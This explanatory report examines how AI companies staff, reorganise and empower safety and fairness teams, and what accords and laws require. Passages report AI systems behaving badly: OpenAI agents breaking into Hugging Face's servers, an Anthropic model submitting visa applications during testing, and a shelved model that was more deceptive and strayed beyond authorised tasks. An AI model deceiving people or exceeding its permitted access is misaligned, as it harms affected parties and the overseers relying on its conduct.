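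Completing a course is weak evidence that people outside the safety teams work on safety. Time records would be better, if they showed how many hours those people spend on safety tasks. Promotion criteria would also be better, since engineers who lose a bonus for delaying an unsafe launch will learn that the company doesn't want such delays. The most convincing evidence would be a dated list of problems that ordinary product staff found and fixed, or of launches that they delayed. Microsoft has some of this evidence. Team members who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the sensitive uses it reviewed in the year to June 2026, so people outside the central office do bring cases forward. It would help to know how many of those reviews changed or stopped a product.

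### When AI agents do part of the research

Headcount is a less reliable measure of research effort now that people no longer do all the research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would increase about 64-fold in six months. More spending doesn't necessarily produce better results, but a researcher who directs many agents can run experiments that used to need a team. One example in safety research is Anthropic's automated search for ways to get past its biological filters.

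So a small safety team may now do more than its size suggests. The same is true of the people who make models more capable, so the balance depends on which group gains more. A company with 20 safety researchers and 400 capability researchers has 4.8% of its research staff on safety. If agents triple everyone's output, safety still has 4.8% of the output. If they triple the output of capability research but raise that of safety research by only half, safety's share falls to 2.4%, even though the headcount is unchanged. This could easily happen, because agents are most useful where a computer can check the result, and it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a model is hiding its intentions. Safety research could also gain more than capability research on tasks such as attacking filters, where success is obvious.

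Computing power further complicates the count because both agents and experiments need it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Paying all 373 people in Olson's count at the top of OpenAI's advertised salary range would cost about $166 million a year, or 0.4% of that. A company could therefore double its safety staff at little cost and still not give them enough computing power. To show how much it invests in safety, it would have to publish each team's share of computing power alongside its headcount.

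## How safety teams are closed, merged and renamed

The list of teams that OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute in 2026 was out of date within weeks. It named Johannes Heidecke as the leader of Safety Systems, with Preparedness as one of the subteams. Wired reported on July 10 that Heidecke was leaving, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. Any list of safety teams therefore needs a date, and readers of a headline about a "disbanded" team need to find out what happened to its people and their work.

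### What "disbanded" can mean

News reports that a safety team has been shut down can refer to at least three events. In a closure, the work stops, and the staff usually lose their jobs or get unrelated ones. In a dispersal, the company moves the team's members into other groups, where they may or may not continue the same work. In a renaming, the same people continue the same work under a new name.

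One can tell these apart by checking where the people went, whether they still publish, and who now owns the task. After a renaming, nearly the same people still work together and keep publishing papers or test reports. After a dispersal, they work for the same company under different managers, so one can check whether a named person is responsible for the old task. If nobody is responsible and the output has stopped, the company has closed the team in practice, even if every member still works there.

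Publications can mislead because they lag behind the work. In June 2024 OpenAI published research on the inner workings of GPT-4 with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike among its authors, weeks after both had left and the company had broken up the team they led. A paper published soon after a team is broken up is mostly evidence about the old team. A named owner can also mislead, since a company can quickly assign someone a job without giving them time to do it.

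Dispersals are the hardest to judge. Suppose a company splits up a team of ten. Two people resign, and the other eight join product groups, where they spend an average of 30% of their time on the old work. The company can truthfully say that 80% of the team stayed and that the work continues, but the staff time spent on it has dropped from 10 full-time equivalents to 2.4. However, those eight may get more done per hour, because they now sit beside the engineers who can act on their advice. Outsiders rarely learn enough to tell which effect is larger.

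### Four fairness teams, 2020 to 2023

Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, developed model cards. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru says Google fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential documents out of the company.

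Google then put the team, along with others working on responsible AI, under a vice-president, Marian Croak. That May, Croak said the company would double the wider group to 200 people. By all three questions, the team survived as part of a larger group. But the questions don't cover the effect on its researchers, who lost both their leaders after a dispute over a critical paper and may be slower to write another.

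Twitter simply closed its team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. The team had published unflattering studies of the company's systems, including one that found the timeline amplified right-leaning politics more than left-leaning politics in six of seven countries. In November 2022, a week after buying Twitter, Elon Musk laid off about half of the company's staff, including all but one member of this team. He explained the layoffs by saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The studies stopped, and the company announced no successor to the team.

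Microsoft shrank its Ethics and Society team before closing it. The team had about 30 employees in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023). A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere in the company and left about seven. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, during cuts that affected 10,000 employees, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* revealed.

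Meyer (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said its product teams now had people accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. Current and former employees told Platformer that the company no longer had a dedicated team to tie those principles closely to product design. Mackie attributes the decision largely to pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the technology chief, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's models to customers faster.

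Two months after the seven employees lost their jobs, Microsoft still counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, and its Office of Responsible AI stayed open. The headline "Microsoft fires its AI ethics team" would therefore mislead readers about the company's total effort. The employees' complaint could still be right, because the team Microsoft eliminated had helped designers apply the rules that the office writes.

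Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, but nobody is known to have lost a job. Most members moved to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta said it wanted the staff closer to the development of its main products and that they would keep working to prevent harm from AI. Outsiders can't easily check whether they did. Meta named no fairness team to the Future of Life Institute in 2026, but the institute hadn't asked about bias, so someone at Meta may well still be responsible for fairness.

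### Four break-ups at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

The best-known cases on the catastrophic-risk side all come from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*). OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research.

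John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left in August 2024 for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than a purge. The count is rough and partly second-hand, since Kokotajlo had quit in April, but losing nearly half of these staff would matter far more than any reorganisation.

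OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI, which is closer to policy research than to testing models. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 because he wanted to publish with fewer constraints. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI closed the team, moving its economists under the chief economist and its other members to existing teams. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards, citing Brundage's departure and the team's closure.

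In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved all seven members of Mission Alignment to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, including among its own staff. Its main work was communication, not alignment research, so it was probably not a catastrophic-risk team despite its name. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described the team as "created to ensure" that AGI benefits humanity, which makes closing it sound like removing a safeguard. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" but had left that post by August.

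The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team and given its subjects, such as biological and cyber risks, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts agree on who does the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job, so the dispute is mostly about whether several leaders with separate subjects still make up one team.

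Constantin, who published the story without first asking OpenAI for comment, objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". That could matter if, for example, a model could both find security holes and help automate biology research. Two specialists might each judge the risk in their own area acceptable when the combined risk isn't. Jain can look across all the subjects, but a manager with several other duties is a poor substitute for a full-time group. The most accurate entry for Preparedness is that its work continues under named leaders, but its existence as a team is disputed.

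The Preparedness team shares its name with a policy, which adds to the confusion. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns oversight of the policy to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. OpenAI (2026) stated in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The policy and the advisory group can both outlast the team, so neither is evidence that the team still exists.

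Leaders have changed even more often than the teams. In spring 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, an AI newsletter, that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the advisory group for two months. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so "siloed" that staff couldn't tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Agarwal left in July 2026. Heidecke left the same month, after a reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

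Such a merger can help if it gives safety staff a say while a model is still in training, when problems are easier to fix. It can also make one executive responsible for both finishing a model and finding reasons to delay it. OpenAI's teams still existed after the merger, so a yes-or-no list of teams would not have shown the change.

### Departures that close nothing

Several people left AI companies in the same week of February 2026, and news coverage grouped their departures together. Axios reported that an Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had quit, partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher, Zoë Hitzig, had left over ethical concerns. Sharma had led research on safeguards. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT, a serious complaint but one that has little to do with catastrophic risk. At xAI, two co-founders announced their departures and Musk reorganised the company.

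Of the people who left, only Sharma led a safety team, and that team continued its work. Anthropic identified its safeguards group to the Future of Life Institute a few months later, and the group has since published its system for detecting misuse. The xAI departures don't explain why reviewers could find no meaningful safety team there in July, because the co-founders who left were not a safety team.

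A resignation can get wide attention without affecting a safety team. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The warning is evidence of what someone who builds the models thinks about the race between the two companies, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's safety staff shrank.

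David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more relevant because Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an October essay in The Atlantic, Robinson argued that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Robinson also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied to the essay that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both sides could be right, because a company can keep adding practices and still leave staff too little time to follow them.

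Days later OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak was told he was fired for communicating with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

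These accounts don't fully contradict each other, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something a policy forbids. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders can't tell whether that happened, or whether OpenAI would have treated a less critical employee the same way. The three also wrote that the firings had made colleagues more cautious about disagreeing openly. If so, the damage to OpenAI's safety work would go beyond the loss of three people, and counting safety teams would not reveal it.

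Another explanation for OpenAI's departures is that the company was improving its management. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist had left around the same time as senior business executives. One source called the changes an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That may be true of some of them, but the source was anonymous and was describing the whole group. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had been in the job for less than a year.

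### Political pressure on fairness work

All four fairness cases happened before Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, so his administration's campaign against "woke AI" can't have caused them. But the campaign has changed conditions for the teams that remained. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

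An executive order in July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour. The order doesn't stop companies from employing people who measure bias, but a company that wants federal contracts now has a reason to describe that work differently.

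An order from April 2025 probably matters more for fairness teams that check hiring tools. It made enforcement of disparate-impact law a low priority for federal agencies. That law covers practices that apply one rule to everybody but hurt one group more, which is what the four-fifths rule tests for. A firm whose screening model has a ratio of 0.67 therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024. Rejected applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, so the firm has a legal reason to keep measuring the ratio.

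The clearest effect has been on what companies mean by bias. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that the leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to correct this. That August, it took on the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as an adviser on political bias as part of a legal settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political slant within four months of the July order. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but a company that sells a chatbot to the whole country also has a commercial reason to run such tests.

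It is harder to show that older fairness work shrank as a result. OpenAI's name test no longer covers race, perhaps because the subject had become awkward, or perhaps because the automated grader had been less reliable on racial stereotypes. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations actively reducing fairness risks fell, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop if the earlier survey was about as large as the later one. But McKinsey surveyed organisations in many countries and didn't ask why they had stopped. None of this shows that a particular team's budget was cut, and a company that cut one for political reasons would have little reason to announce it.

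### Have fairness teams been cut more often?

The table lists the eight cases. The last column gives the owner at the time of the change, or more recent information where available.

| Team | Date | What happened to the staff | Who took over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | December 2020 to February 2021 | Both leaders left or were fired; the rest joined a larger group | Google's wider responsible AI group |
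| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | All but one laid off | Nobody announced |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 to March 2023 | Most moved; about seven laid off | Product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Moved, mostly to generative AI | The groups they joined |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; others moved or left | Other alignment researchers |
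| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Leader resigned; others moved | Several teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | All seven moved | Unclear; the chief futurist has since left |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | July 2026 | Apparently all kept their jobs | Research leaders under the head of safety |

Two of the four fairness teams ended in layoffs, compared with none of the four catastrophic-risk teams. Companies may treat fairness staff as more expendable, but the difference could also be chance. If two layoffs fell at random among the eight teams, both would hit fairness teams 6 times in 28, or about 21% of the time. Timing could also explain the difference, because Twitter and Microsoft were cutting thousands of jobs of every kind in 2022 and 2023, while OpenAI was growing quickly and had other work to offer. All four catastrophic-risk teams in the table were at OpenAI,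 so its practices can't be separated from how such teams fare in general.

Even a much longer list of break-ups wouldn't show which kind of team companies cut more often unless we also knew how many teams of each kind had existed. Suppose 40 companies had fairness teams, eight had catastrophic-risk teams, and reporters found four break-ups of each kind over five years. The yearly rate would be 2% for fairness teams and 10% for catastrophic-risk teams. If another 20 fairness teams had closed unreported, their true rate would be 12%, higher than the rate for catastrophic-risk teams.

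Some closures have probably gone unreported, because reporters are more likely to hear about OpenAI reassigning seven people than about a regional bank cutting two fairness statisticians. The table also omits some cases that the press reported. Meta closed a Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in 2022, and Google split up a team of about 30 with the same name in early 2024. Both teams looked for possible harms in new products, so they could be classed as either fairness teams or governance offices.

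A fair comparison would list the teams that exist on a fixed date and check each one two years later, including those that never made the news. The 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute could serve as the list for catastrophic-risk teams, but nobody has an equivalent list of fairness teams.

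## What companies are obliged to have, and what power the teams hold

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would have an internal team to check the safety of its most capable AI models. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Their promise is voluntary, and binding laws mostly require a policy or a result and let companies decide who does the work. A company that has a safety team doesn't necessarily have to follow its advice.

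### The White House accord

The six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, a company monitors what its frontier models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor makes a separate assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three.

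The internal team's job is therefore closer to auditing than to research. The people who test a model for weapons knowledge or build its filters belong to the first layer, and the team in the second layer checks their work. But the White House described the job more loosely when it announced deadlines on December 3. Each company is supposed to have its own team and an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Several teams at Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor model safety, so those companies could meet the deadline by pointing to staff they have. SpaceX probably has more to do, since reviewers found no meaningful safety team at xAI in July, and the White House gave it four weeks.

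The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. Roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are due by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't started work.

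The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but the Chinese technology site IT Home reported that these still aren't fully defined. Mascellino's account of the September text gives some examples, and bias isn't one of them. So the accord creates work for catastrophic-risk teams and auditors, but probably none for fairness teams.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026) summarises Semafor and Politico reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. A company that helps write its own obligations will choose ones it can meet, and at least four of the six signatories already had safety teams. The dates are still useful,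 because from January anyone can ask each company to name its safety team and its auditor.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. This is weak evidence that either company cares less about safety. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for a law requiring government tests of the most advanced models before release, a much stronger demand than any in the accord. No company based outside the United States signed either, so the accord doesn't cover Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

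The accord's main ideas are at least three years old. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, asked 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 safety practices. Outside audits of models came third by average support, with 98% in favour. A board risk committee came 26th and an internal audit team 36th, though a majority backed 49 of the 50 practices. The internal audit team in the survey was more independent than the accord's appears to be, because senior management would not control it and it would report directly to the board.

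The administration's one other demand came in October, when its AI task force told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The reporting demand doesn't require a company to have a team, but it gives the company a reason to employ people who monitor its models, because it can't report an incident that nobody notices.

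### A team, a person or a policy

The table compares the main sources of obligation. The ones that ask for a team are both voluntary.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | Six US companies | A team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Chinese industry commitments, updated 2025 | Companies that sign, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | A safety leader and specialised teams | No |
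| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Twenty companies | A published safety framework, with roles and resources to carry it out | No |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies that sign | Responsible executives, resources and a safety framework | Voluntary, but the law behind it is binding |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework | Yes |

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Z.ai and Mistral,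 which both signed in Seoul, still had none when the Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline. The pledge has no penalty for missing it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal force. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signing is the simplest way to show that they do. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. Measuring these creates work for a catastrophic-risk team, though the code doesn't explicitly require one.

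The code is stricter about executives. A company that signs must make a senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring its risk work, and that executive may not also run research or product development. OpenAI has signed, and its safety teams now answer to a vice-president of research and safety, so it would need to give this role to someone else. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

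California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted by METR. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't say that this must include a team. However, if a company's framework says that a named team will test every model before release, closing that team without changing the framework could break the law. The company can avoid this by rewriting the framework, but it must publish any major change and give its reasons.

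The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company making $500 million a year, the smallest that the law counts as large. Bad publicity would probably cost more. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers see these as a real way to hold companies to account if the state enforces the requirement.

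SB 53 also protects some individual safety staff. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so the law might not have helped the researcher OpenAI fired for communicating with METR.

European privacy law is a stronger model. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management and cannot be dismissed or penalised for doing the job. None of the five sources in the table protects a safety team as a whole in this way.

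### Laws that create work for fairness teams

Anti-discrimination law is older than the rules on frontier models and covers far more companies. It generally prohibits an outcome without saying who must prevent it. Under the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a hiring test that puts one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason, even if another firm built the test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, which is hard if nobody at the lender understands its model.

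Under California regulations in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence when a rejected applicant sues. This gives the employer's lawyers a reason to want a fairness team, or at least a consultant. They also have a reason to worry about what the team writes down, since a report of a problem the employer didn't fix would help the applicant.

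New York City goes further and requires an independent audit. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish the results of a yearly bias audit, including selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no fairness specialist can more easily conclude that it has nothing to audit.

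The EU's AI Act treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Developers of AI systems for these uses must examine their training data for likely biases. Companies that use the systems must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee them. The requirement for authority is unusual in these rules, and it matters because someone who notices a biased result can do little about it without the power to overrule the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

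Fairness also appears in two of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared. Nvidia's framework lists unlawful discrimination at scale among its frontier risks, and Cohere's covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. A fairness specialist at either company could at least argue that the framework covers their work. The other ten frameworks mostly leave the subject to other policies.

### Advising, delaying, blocking and appealing

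A safety team that can only advise writes a report, and an executive decides what to do with it. A team with the power to delay can hold up a release until it finishes its tests. If a team has the power to block a release, executives cannot release the model over its objection. If executives overrule a team, it may be able to appeal to the board.

A power to delay can matter more than it seems, because the team only has to show that a required test isn't finished, not that the model is dangerous. But the power is weak if executives can shorten the test, so a team allowed to take as long as it needs is in a much stronger position than one given a week.

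OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group. OpenAI also has a board-level safety committee, which can halt a release under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. It is less clear whether safety staff can count on reaching the board when executives disagree with them.

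The reviewers found bigger gaps at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. Meta's framework gives the board no power over release decisions. xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to decide and no body to advise or audit, so the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed, partly because it puts an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out and provides for outside reviews.

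There is a reasonable case for letting executives overrule a safety team. The team gets blamed if a model does harm but gets little credit if it does good, so it could easily block too much. An executive can weigh the harm against the good and answer for the result. But executives also answer to investors and watch competitors' releases, and those pressures favour going ahead. A company could allow overrides but require the executive to send the board written reasons within a day, which would add very little burden when the reasons are good.

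Rules written in advance can also give a team power. If a framework requires development to stop when a model crosses a threshold, the team that measures the model can in effect stop development. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that four of those six had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The index doesn't grade the other two, Microsoft and G42.

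This change moves power from safety teams to executives. A safety team can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it has no special knowledge of whether a rival in another country will stop too, so executives make the decision once it depends on rivals.

Even a veto over releases wouldn't cover how a company uses a model before release. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If the danger is that the model will interfere with the company's own computers or research, a team that can block only the public release may act too late. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this timing, so the others may do the same or worse.

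Staff who lose an internal argument may want to raise their concerns elsewhere, which is risky without protection. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta have shared some details of theirs, but reviewers found that Meta had fallen short of its policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

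### The model that OpenAI shelved

A safety test did stop a release in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 28). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

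This is good evidence that safety work at OpenAI can affect a major product. It is weaker evidence about the team's power, because the public accounts don't describe a disagreement. If Jain recommended shelving the model and the executives agreed, the case doesn't show whether they could have overruled the recommendation, which is the possibility that worries the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

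The timing also made it easier to agree. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's servers, and the White House lunch took place the day after the news came out. Launching a model known for deception that autumn would have been embarrassing as well as unsafe. OpenAI also had a successor nearly ready, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, so shelving the earlier model delayed it by only a month or two. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In practice, OpenAI's standard may be that a new model should behave no worse than the last one.

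Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, however, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarises. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The break-in may have made OpenAI more willing to listen. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. One shelved model is too little evidence to tell whether this willingness will last once a competitor is ahead.

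### An outside check on Anthropic's safety case

Executives need good tests to judge a team's advice well, and outsiders can't judge it at all unless the company shares the evidence. In October 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that argued catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. METR had access to material that Anthropic left out of the public version.

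METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But it based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If a conclusion of "low risk" rests on a model's limited ability, it could stop being true within a few releases, because Anthropic is trying to remove those limits. A conclusion based on good safeguards should last longer, since we can expect them to keep working for a while as models improve.

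The unpublished material made METR more worried about Anthropic's monitoring, because some of the examples suggested it was weaker than the public evidence implied. An outside reader of the risk report could not have known this, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers access to confidential evidence. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a partly unfavourable review. METR could publish its opinion, but it had no power to make Anthropic change its monitoring or hold back a model.

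The auditors that the six companies are hiring under the White House accord may have less independence than this. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers consider payment by developers a limit on the independence of outside testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Financial auditing has the same problem, but the law there addresses it through licences, professional standards and penalties for auditors who overlook fraud, and the accord has no equivalent. It would help if the companies published each auditor's full findings, or at least let the auditor say publicly whether the company had removed anything important.

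### How much authority fairness teams have

Most evidence on the authority of fairness teams comes from interviews, and the best-known studies are now several years old. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Interviewees most commonly described companies that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press, rewarded staff for other things, and held nobody clearly accountable for the results. In such a company, a fairness specialist's influence depends on press coverage and peaks after a scandal, when the harm has already happened.

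Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar problems among workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies organised work around launches, so concerns that might delay a launch were unwelcome. Managers set numerical goals, but ethical improvements are often hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on to persuade product teams. Workers who raised concerns took a personal risk, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised groups.

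The teams relied mainly on persuasion because they had little formal power. Reorganisations do more damage to a team in this position than to one that can block a launch, because it has to win the goodwill of each new product manager. The manager has to deal with a team that can block a launch anyway.

Deng and colleagues found that dedicated jobs and regular procedures have become more common since then, but more procedures don't necessarily give a team more authority. A fairness team gains work but no power if the company requires a bias test before each launch and lets the product manager decide what counts as passing.

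Banks may be an exception. In 2011 US regulators told them to have their models checked by people who didn't build them, and to give these people explicit authority to challenge the developers and take their findings to senior management. The guidance was about models that are wrong or misused, not specifically about bias. But a statistician who checks loan models for unequal error rates in this role has a formal right to be heard, which the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study mostly lacked. Lists of AI safety teams may leave out such statisticians.
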